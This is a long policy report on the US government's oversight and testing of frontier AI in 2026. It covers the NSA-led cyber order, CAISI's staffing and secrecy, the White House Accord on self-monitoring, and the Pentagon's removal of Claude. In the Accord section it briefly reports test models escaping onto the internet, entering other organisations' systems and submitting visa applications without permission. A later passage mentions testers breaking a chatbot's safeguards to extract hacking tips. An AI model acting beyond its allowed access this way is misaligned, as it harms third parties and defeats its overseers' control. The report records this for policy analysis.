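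Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at hacking. It can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the NSA's director says yes, the developer can let the government use the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include a bank and an electricity company, which would use the model to find holes in their own systems before attackers can. The developer then releases the model more widely.

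The developer can decline at each step. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government three days. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but with "mandatory implications". This seems right, because a company that sells to the government and has watched what happened to Anthropic may not feel free to refuse. The paper also calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release, but this overlooks the three testing agreements CAISI had signed the month before.

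The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the head of NIST, and BGR notes that the May draft left the department out of the consultation. The administration was moving the most sensitive testing from CAISI, a small civilian unit that published some of its work, to an intelligence agency that publishes very little.

Other parts of the order concern defence. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. CISA was to help state governments, rural hospitals and small banks get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". If Mythos was a covered model, CISA had been told to help others use a product that Trump had in February told every agency to stop using.

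### Should the government publish its tests?

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the Journal's report relied on several people familiar with the matter and intensified a debate over who should assess these models.

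Although its cover is dated 8 July, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so it came out well after the reported instruction. Officials may have meant the halt to cover only American models, or made an exception for a report that shows American models ahead. By November the unit had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

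Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected early, in a 26 June letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign governments might steal American technology or corrupt training data. He wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

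There are good reasons for some secrecy. A foreign intelligence service can use exact public scores to identify the model most worth stealing. Publishing the questions can ruin a test, because the next generation of models may learn from them. The NSA may also build tests around software flaws that only it knows about, and even describing such a test could reveal the flaw.

These reasons apply much better to the NSA's tests than to CAISI's. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI published scores, settings and margins of error but withheld the sensitive biology questions. Readers could see, for instance, that it had tested the American models without their filters in one part and with them in another. If only officials can read such details, outsiders cannot catch a mistake or a politically convenient choice of method. Developers could also advertise their best results more freely, since no published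 government score would contradict them.

If CAISI publishes only on Chinese models, its reports will also be less convincing, even if they are accurate. A government tester that reports only the weaknesses of foreign products appears to be promoting domestic ones.

The administration has kept the voluntary framework secret too. It finished the document in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several agencies for information. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports allegations that the government could use the framework to hide corruption. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement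 in September, but Cairncross's office later refused to hand over key documents.

The allegation of corruption is unproven, but the secrecy encourages such allegations. Early access to a model like Mythos is worth money, and the government helps choose which companies get it. The administration could publish the rules for choosing them without revealing any flaw or test question. It has a better case for hiding the exact threshold for a covered model, since a developer who knew it could design a model to fall just below it.

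### "We trust Anthropic"

Two senior officials contradicted each other about Anthropic in early September. On the 2nd, Axios published an interview with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. Lutnick said yes when asked whether he trusted Amodei, and added, "We trust Anthropic." He said the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". The next day, Emil Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

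Michael was right that the section 4713 designation still applied, but he slightly overstated its reach when he referred to the whole defence industry. The designation did not cover contractors' other business.

Lutnick's meaning is less clear. Anthropic had not given up the two restrictions, so he can hardly have meant the Pentagon's main demand. Curi suggests that personalities played a part in the conflict and that Anthropic had been giving its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House. The Commerce Department and the Pentagon also wanted different things from Anthropic. Commerce needed access to models for testing, which the company was willing to give, while the Pentagon wanted to decide for itself how to use them.

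Both men could therefore have been honestly describing their own department's experience. But Lutnick's answer weakens the argument that Anthropic might sabotage its models, because if officials believed that, the department that tests those models should have been among the first to worry.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both work with the Pentagon on classified AI, are not among them.

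The two-page accord came after Anthropic reported four accidents in which Claude models got onto the internet during testing and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

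Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael. The task force deals with Anthropic about safety, and Michael called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" in March.

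The force's first action also concerned Anthropic. A model the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told developers to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a "failure to take responsibility".

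On 3 December the White House announced dates it had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them below.

| What each company has promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A staff team that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
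| Basic in-house standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

Outsiders will easily be able to check some of these promises, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. They will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor does any good. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The terms made public so far do not commit the companies to publishing the results.

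The audit is only loosely similar to a financial audit. A listed company's financial auditor applies common accounting rules and answers to a regulator. Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor and has another month to finish the internal standards that the auditor will presumably check. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, so this may improve, but an auditor who starts in January could approve a company for following weak rules.

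ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The December dates did not add a government inspection. If a model escaped from a test, the company's own team would have to notice it first. The task force would learn of the escape if the company followed the instruction to report it, but the company would face no new penalty for failing to do so.

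The government could still stop buying from a company that broke its promises. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against businesses that deceive their customers, which might include a developer that falsely claimed to have passed an audit. Ferguson would be well placed to start such a case, though it could be difficult to prove that customers had relied on the claim.

### The cryptography disclosure

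A more impressive case of cooperation became public on 5 December, two days after the deadlines, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The statement said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they can't be fixed by correcting code, and users have to switch to different encryption methods.

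NIST has already published such methods, designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the new weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now but will now finish in the first half of 2027. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. This gives defenders time, but perhaps not much, since the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

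The government had issued its own warnings on 2 December, and they did not quite agree. In one, the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, because an enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has worked out how. A flaw nobody can yet exploit may therefore still endanger a secret that has to last ten years.

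The June order did not require the companies to report what they had found. Anthropic reported its discovery to the government anyway, while the defence department still officially treated it as a supply-chain risk, and the NSA, which is part of that department, acted on the information. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's description of the company as a "hostile party", since a hostile company could have sold the discovery or kept quiet about it. It does not undermine the appeals court's reading of section 4713, which depends on Anthropic's limits on Claude and not on the company's loyalty.

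The arrangement also forces everyone else to trust the two companies and few officials who now know where some of the internet's encryption is weak. The NSA's position is particularly awkward because it protects American communications and also spies on foreign ones, and a weakness helps its spying for as long as it stays unknown. The companies are not publishing exactly when they made their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the agency knew before it warned the public.

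## What have staff changes done to the government's technical capacity?

The government can still test frontier models, but since early 2025 it has lost many technical staff and several of their leaders. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, seems to have kept some of its strongest researchers but has struggled to keep a director. The Pentagon's AI office lost several senior leaders. Hegseth cut the civilian posts in the Pentagon's weapons-testing office by two-thirds, though some later returned. It is much harder to show that the government has become worse at evaluating AI systems.

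### What it takes to judge a model

Technical capacity is the government's ability to check companies' claims with its own staff, access and equipment. For example, when Anthropic and OpenAI told the government that some widely used encryption was weak, officials needed mathematicians who could tell whether the companies were right.

Suppose a developer says its new model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous virus. To test this, the government needs biologists who know which steps are hardest and engineers who can draw out everything the model can do. Some of them need security clearances, because some of the correct answers are classified. They also need computing power for thousands of trials, and they need the developer's trust because CAISI cannot make a company hand over an unreleased model.

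Technical capacity also depends on continuity. A test score means little unless somebody has tested earlier models in the same way, and the people who wrote a test know its weak points. An agency can rent more computers in a few days, but a new expert may wait months for a security clearance and take longer to win the companies' trust. Losing two good testers can therefore do more damage than losing twenty administrators, so headcount is only a rough measure of capacity.

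### The 2025 cuts at NIST

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. She wrote that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). The director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had left a few weeks earlier, so neither body had a permanent head when the administration began cutting staff.

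On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, who are typically in their first year and easier to fire, expected to lose their jobs. Most of CAISI's staff were on probation because the unit was so new, and Axios wrote that the cuts would gut it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, says Axios's sources expected 497 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees to be cut. The legal writer Kevin Frazier warned of *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025).

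The firings on 3 March were much smaller. According to Axios (2025), the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, none of them technical staff. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handle subsidies for chip factories. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) describes the 42 as people hired under a law that let NIST recruit scientists and engineers, so a few may have been more technical than Axios reported. Neither outlet says how many of the 73 worked on AI. If Axios is right, none of them tested models, and the forecast of 497 did not come true.

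NIST then lost far more people without mass firings. More than 700 employees left during 2025, according to federal personnel data in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). The agency shrank by 17%, compared with about 10% for the whole civilian government. The data show no formal layoffs, and only about 80 of those who left took the administration's main offer, which let employees resign and keep drawing their salary for some months. A hiring freeze made it hard to replace the people who left. At the science agencies Zhang examined, new employees made up at most 2% of the workforce.

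NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, whose AI programmes work with CAISI, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289 in early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The chief of its Computer Security Division and the heads of two groups there also left, according to HSToday's *NIST Hit by Wave of Key Cyber Departures*. These people mostly worked on computer security, but testers measuring how well a model can hack need colleagues with that knowledge. Frazier's warning was roughly right about NIST, though most people left by routes other than the one he was writing about.

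### CAISI's search for a director

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the unit's name and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The unit's work changed less. In a presentation that month, NIST's acting director said CAISI would stay within NIST and be the industry's main contact for testing (Burkhardt 2025, in *NIST Announcements*). A year later, two people familiar with CAISI said it was testing and researching frontier models as it always had, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

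In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration in court. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, also citing the Post, adds that the White House acted after realising where he had worked. Burns had listed the job publicly on his LinkedIn profile.

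The Commerce Department gave a milder account, saying it had thanked Burns and decided to "move in a different direction", and people familiar with the matter said he was still being onboarded at the time (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, which implies that he had already started, but it was later corrected. The Post's version seems more likely, because the department never explained why it had changed its mind about a man it had just hired. But all the evidence about the White House's motive comes from anonymous sources.

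The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. Fall clearly knew how to manage scientists and deal with national security agencies. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. Johnson pointed out in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Fall left just as the White House was relying more on CAISI to work out which models were a real jump in ability.

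A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, but in April the department had called him CAISI's "next Director" without mentioning a time limit. The department expected to name a successor within weeks of his resignation. ABC News reported that CAISI still had no permanent head in early November and that Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who became director of NIST on 30 June, was running both CAISI and NIST.

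On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, its science and cyber directors, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, at about the time of the Burns affair, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run CAISI. CAISI still formally belonged to the Commerce Department in November, but two former officials told the Associated Press that month, in a story ABC News carried, that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

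### How small is CAISI?

CAISI probably had about 30 people in mid-2026. The best evidence is a comparison with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer says this is more than three times as many as CAISI. If CAISI did have about 30 people, the three officials bound for the White House were a tenth of its staff, and presumably some of the most experienced.

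CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. By that count, the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Each of the Pentagon's four awards to AI developers in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million, twenty times CAISI's regular annual budget.

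CAISI's budget affects how much it can test and whom it can hire. A small unit can examine one model closely, but if three developers release models in the same month, it may have to choose which dangers to test for. CAISI also has to compete for staff with companies that pay far more than the government.

### The Pentagon's AI office

CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, began losing people in early 2025. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* names five senior officials who had left, including the director of the Defense Digital Service, who left with her team, and an official who had overseen acquisitions. An official told the outlet that the office was "clearly in crisis". DefenseScoop reported that CDAO's first deputy chief, who had run the office between permanent heads, also planned to leave. The Pentagon also abolished CDAO's chief technology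 officer position, according to budget papers described by DefenseScoop.

CDAO would not say how many people had left. A defence official said that many of the changes matched staff to the office's functions, and that the departures showed how good its people were. Emil Michael, who now oversees CDAO, said in December that "a lot of the good talent left" because the office was not turning its work into usable products. Michael arrived at the Pentagon on 20 May 2025, after most of the departures that DefenseScoop had named. Officials who had been there also blamed the administration's drive to shrink the workforce, and both explanations may be partly true.

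CDAO's leadership has changed often too. Douglas Matty took over in April 2025 and left in December to work on Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025). Cameron Stanley, the current chief, is the fourth permanent chief since 2022. He came from Amazon Web Services and had earlier been chief data officer for the Pentagon's intelligence office, according to CDAO's *Leadership* page.

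The Pentagon has also been hiring. In an interview carried by George Washington University, Michael said he was on a "recruiting binge" for CDAO but admitted that rebuilding was hard because industry paid AI experts so well. In March 2026 Gavin Kliger became the Pentagon's chief data officer. He had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Elon Musk led in 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2026). His job includes "working directly with America's frontier AI labs", according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Taps Gavin Kliger as CDO Amid AI Push*.

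There is some evidence that the office now works faster. In August 2025 the Pentagon put it under Michael's research and engineering office, a change that CDAO (2025) said would speed up its work. Some analysts had feared that the move would bury the office, but Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had let CDAO "move much more quickly". Mapes had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Pentagon did launch GenAI.mil in December 2025.

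Getting software to users quickly is a different skill from judging whether it is safe. Michael mistakenly warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. The Pentagon or cloud-provider staff who ran those systems would probably have known this was wrong, so his mistake does not necessarily mean that the Pentagon lacked experts. Michael was negotiating with Anthropic while assessing its risk, and he may not have asked them.

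### The weapons testers

The Pentagon also has an office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose staff oversee the armed services' tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. DOT&E is therefore important for any rule that autonomous weapons must pass such tests. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists autonomy and AI among the technologies that testers have to keep up with.

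In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, saying a review had found redundant work, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists 89 civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that Hegseth had cut nearly 100 civilian posts, but GAO's figures show a loss of 59, with 15 later restored.

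The recovery was uneven. The team that tests defences against cyberattacks fell from ten posts to five, then rose to nine. The land warfare team fell from 19 to four and had only five in January.

| Organisation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | About 3,400 staff in February 2025 | Shrank by 17% in 2025 |
| NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | About 378 | 289 in early 2026 |
| CAISI | Unknown | Probably about 30 in mid-2026 |
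| DOT&E (civilian posts only) | 89 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025; 45 in January 2026 |

The number of weapons programmes DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. Some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed its oversight, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

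DOT&E's staff told GAO that each of them now covered more programmes, often outside their own field, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. GAO concluded that the changes had streamlined some processes but that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO identified this as a risk and did not point to a weapon that had failed because of it. Former officials had told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without making weapons less safe. That may be true of a new truck, which the Army has plenty of experience in testing, but it is less reassuring for a drone that picks its own targets, because far fewer people in the services know how to test one.

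### Advisers in the White House

The White House has lost many of its AI advisers too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that David Sacks moved from AI czar to the president's council of science advisers earlier in 2026, and that fellow Silicon Valley adviser Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council took up their agenda. Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, was also about to leave, which Axios wrote would further deplete the administration's technical expertise.

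Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, filled much of the gap. She was a political strategist who had not usually worked on AI, but she coordinated the departments for about eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Then she left too. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a lawyer by training, as his new AI czar. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Government Executive's *White House*), so he has good reason to want CAISI's staff nearby.

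The loss of Sacks and Krishnan matters for a different reason from the losses at NIST. They came from the investment business and did not test models, but they knew the companies well and could get the president's attention. Without such people, a tester's findings may reach the White House but mean little to anyone there.

### Moving between government and the labs

Most people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The government would struggle to assemble such a team if it refused to hire from the labs.

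Officials may go easy on a former or future employer, and Kelly's move to Anthropic raised that suspicion. There is no evidence that she favoured the company while in office, and OpenAI got a similar testing agreement at the same time. But outsiders cannot know whether an official negotiating with a company hoped to work there later, so such moves invite suspicion even when nothing improper has happened.

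Conservative critics traced a longer connection between Anthropic and Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI in the Biden White House and later advised the company. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Georgetown University kept paying his salary while he was in government, and that the government reimbursed it. His research centre at Georgetown got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. These links show that the people who shaped Biden's AI policy moved in the same circles as Anthropic's backers, but they are weak evidence of a payment for influence because taxpayers covered Buchanan's salary.

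The White House reasonably worried that Burns had a conflict of interest. Its lawyers were fighting his former employer, Anthropic, in two courts, and CAISI was about to help assess Mythos, Anthropic's most dangerous model. Federal ethics rules offer a partial remedy. Officials generally cannot work on matters in which they have a financial stake, and new appointees normally stay out of matters involving a recent employer for a year. Burns could have sold any shares he held and left tests of Anthropic's models to a deputy, but a director who could not work on those models would be of limited use to CAISI.

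The administration has not applied this caution evenly. Stanley came to the Pentagon's AI office from Amazon Web Services, a Pentagon supplier, and Kliger came from a team led by Musk, whose company supplies Grok. Neither appointment proves favouritism, and Stanley already had defence experience. But the appointments suggest that Burns's trouble was his link with Anthropic more than industry ties in general.

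Excluding people on that basis could weaken the government's technical capacity. Anthropic employs a large share of the researchers who study how models fail, and many of them might now assume that applying to CAISI is pointless. There is no public evidence yet that anyone has turned down a job there because of what happened to Burns, though such decisions rarely become public.

### Is the government producing less?

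CAISI's public output is a poor guide to its technical capacity, because the administration has told it to stop publishing results on leading models. It could do excellent work on those models without publishing any of it.

The clearest sign of weakness is that OpenAI's published account of the risks of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable, describe several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. The British team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and extracted hacking tips in about six hours, The Star reported. CAISI might have found similar problems and reported them privately, but the British institute has three times the staff, so it probably still found more.

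NIST's programme for checking encryption products cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026. David Hawes, who runs the programme, told a federal advisory board that this happened "in spite of the loss" of people, and he believed the work would have sped up more with more staff. The last 30 checks had taken an average of 348 days each. Those delays matter more since the December warning about encryption, because agencies need NIST to check the products that will replace the weak ones.

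Several signs also suggest that CAISI can still do its job. It signed three new testing agreements in May 2026, though Transformer reports that the Commerce Department soon removed the details from its website without explanation. It also published a detailed evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 during the summer. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it considers CAISI's testers competent, although a developer might just prefer a friendly federal tester to 50 state regulators.

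The staff changes have more visibly damaged CAISI's leadership than its technical capacity. Its researchers still have access to models and can run difficult tests, but they have had no steady leader to defend their budget or make sure that anyone uses their results.

### Would White House control help?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models because of concerns about their hacking abilities, and Anthropic took them offline. The department lifted the controls about two weeks later. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the models only days before they went offline, and that its results had little influence on the decision. The decision resulted from a struggle among Sacks, Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

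According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company had a strong incentive to present the researchers' view favourably. But if its account was accurate, the government's own testers had highly relevant knowledge that the decision-makers hardly used.

The best argument for moving CAISI closer to the White House is that nobody is legally required to listen to it, so its influence depends on who its leaders can talk to. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for the October plan. Supporters also think the president's attention could bring CAISI more money, according to ABC News, but its regular budget was still $10 million in November.

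Critics answer that officials who report to the president's staff may soften or bury a result that embarrasses the administration or a favoured company. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The White House reportedly removed Burns after four days as director, and testers who saw that may hesitate to tell the president's advisers that a model they like is unsafe.

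The British institute shows that closeness to political leaders does not have to undermine a testing body. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, but developers regularly include the institute's findings in their own documents, so outsiders would probably notice if those findings stopped appearing. CAISI no longer has that protection, and an informal reporting line exposes it to more political pressure without giving it any new legal authority.

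Congress could give CAISI both influence and some independence. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in late June, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. A House spending limit kept the bill's supporters from going higher. A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million and let CAISI license outside auditors of AI models. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. The move might solve the problems of computing power and clearances, but it would disrupt a team of about 30 people that has already had too many changes of leadership.

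## Has the pressure changed what developers and the Pentagon do?

The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, and Anthropic has kept both of the restrictions that started the dispute. Anthropic lost some government business, but its sales grew so quickly in 2026 that the loss is hard to see. The pressure's effect on other developers is less clear, because several were already moving towards military work.

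An effect counts as documented when good evidence supports both the change and its cause. It is plausible when the change would make sense but the evidence is incomplete or something else could explain it. It is unsupported when the claim rests on little more than timing or guesswork.

### Removing Claude

The Pentagon blacklisted Claude while using it in the war with Iran. The Next Web (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Claude was one of the main tools in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which operators in the Middle East used to manage data for the war. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

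The chief information officer's 180-day deadline for the Pentagon expired at the beginning of September. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael saying on 10 September that "about 90%" had moved and that Palantir's Maven work had switched "months ago". In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

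The removal is a documented effect of the dispute, though it took a few weeks longer than the order allowed. The percentages are less reliable. Nobody has explained what counts as a workflow, so a tool that summarises emails may count as much as one that helps choose targets. Michael had also led the fight with Anthropic and had a strong reason to make the change look easy.

It is also unclear whether "stopped" includes the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around April that the agency had begun deploying Mythos. If the agency still uses Mythos, the Pentagon has removed Claude from its military systems but still uses an Anthropic model.

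### Contractors left before the letters arrived

Some contractors moved faster than the Pentagon. Reuters reported on 3 March that Lockheed Martin and other defence companies were expected to remove Anthropic's technology from their supply chains, according to Capital Brief. An investor in defence start-ups told the same outlet that most of his companies had large defence contracts and were therefore "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements", and some were already replacing Claude.

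Anthropic did not receive the formal designations until the evening of 4 March. The companies that acted before then were reacting to posts by Trump and Hegseth, and the government's lawyer later said one of those posts had no legal effect. This is probably the best documented case of informal pressure working in the dispute.

It also cost the contractors money. Trade associations told the California court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said some members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The associations gave no total and were arguing for Anthropic's side, but removing a model from a finished product almost certainly costs money.

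### Did the military lose anything?

Michael told reporters that the change had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok much faster than both. He may be right, but the users may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. Models improve every few months, and Anthropic was presumably not installing its latest ones on classified networks after it was blacklisted.

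One official's praise for Claude is weaker counterevidence than it first seems. The unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, but blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where staff could not connect a model to their inbox or build agents with it. Claude was never on that platform because the talks about putting it there failed. The complaint is about bad software around the models, and it would probably be just as true if Anthropic had signed.

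A proper test would compare the old and new models on the same military tasks and count the hours engineers spent on the switch. Michael cited no such test. Some temporary loss of ability is plausible, particularly in the spring, when the Pentagon had to prepare replacements during a war, but the evidence doesn't support a lasting loss.

The dispute may have helped the Pentagon. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it, since any developer can fall behind. He is right, and the military now has several suppliers on its classified networks. But it would probably have ended up with several even without the dispute, though perhaps not by the summer of 2026, because the Pentagon had made awards to four developers in July 2025 and wanted their newest models quickly.

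### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic said in court that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

The known losses are much smaller. The Pentagon ended an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a partner that had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. That case is significant because the agency has nothing to do with defence. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions.

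Meanwhile the company's revenue grew from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third. The first figure comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which reconstructs the company's finances from press reports, and the second from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). At the third-quarter rate, the full value of the cancelled Pentagon agreement is a little more than one day's revenue.

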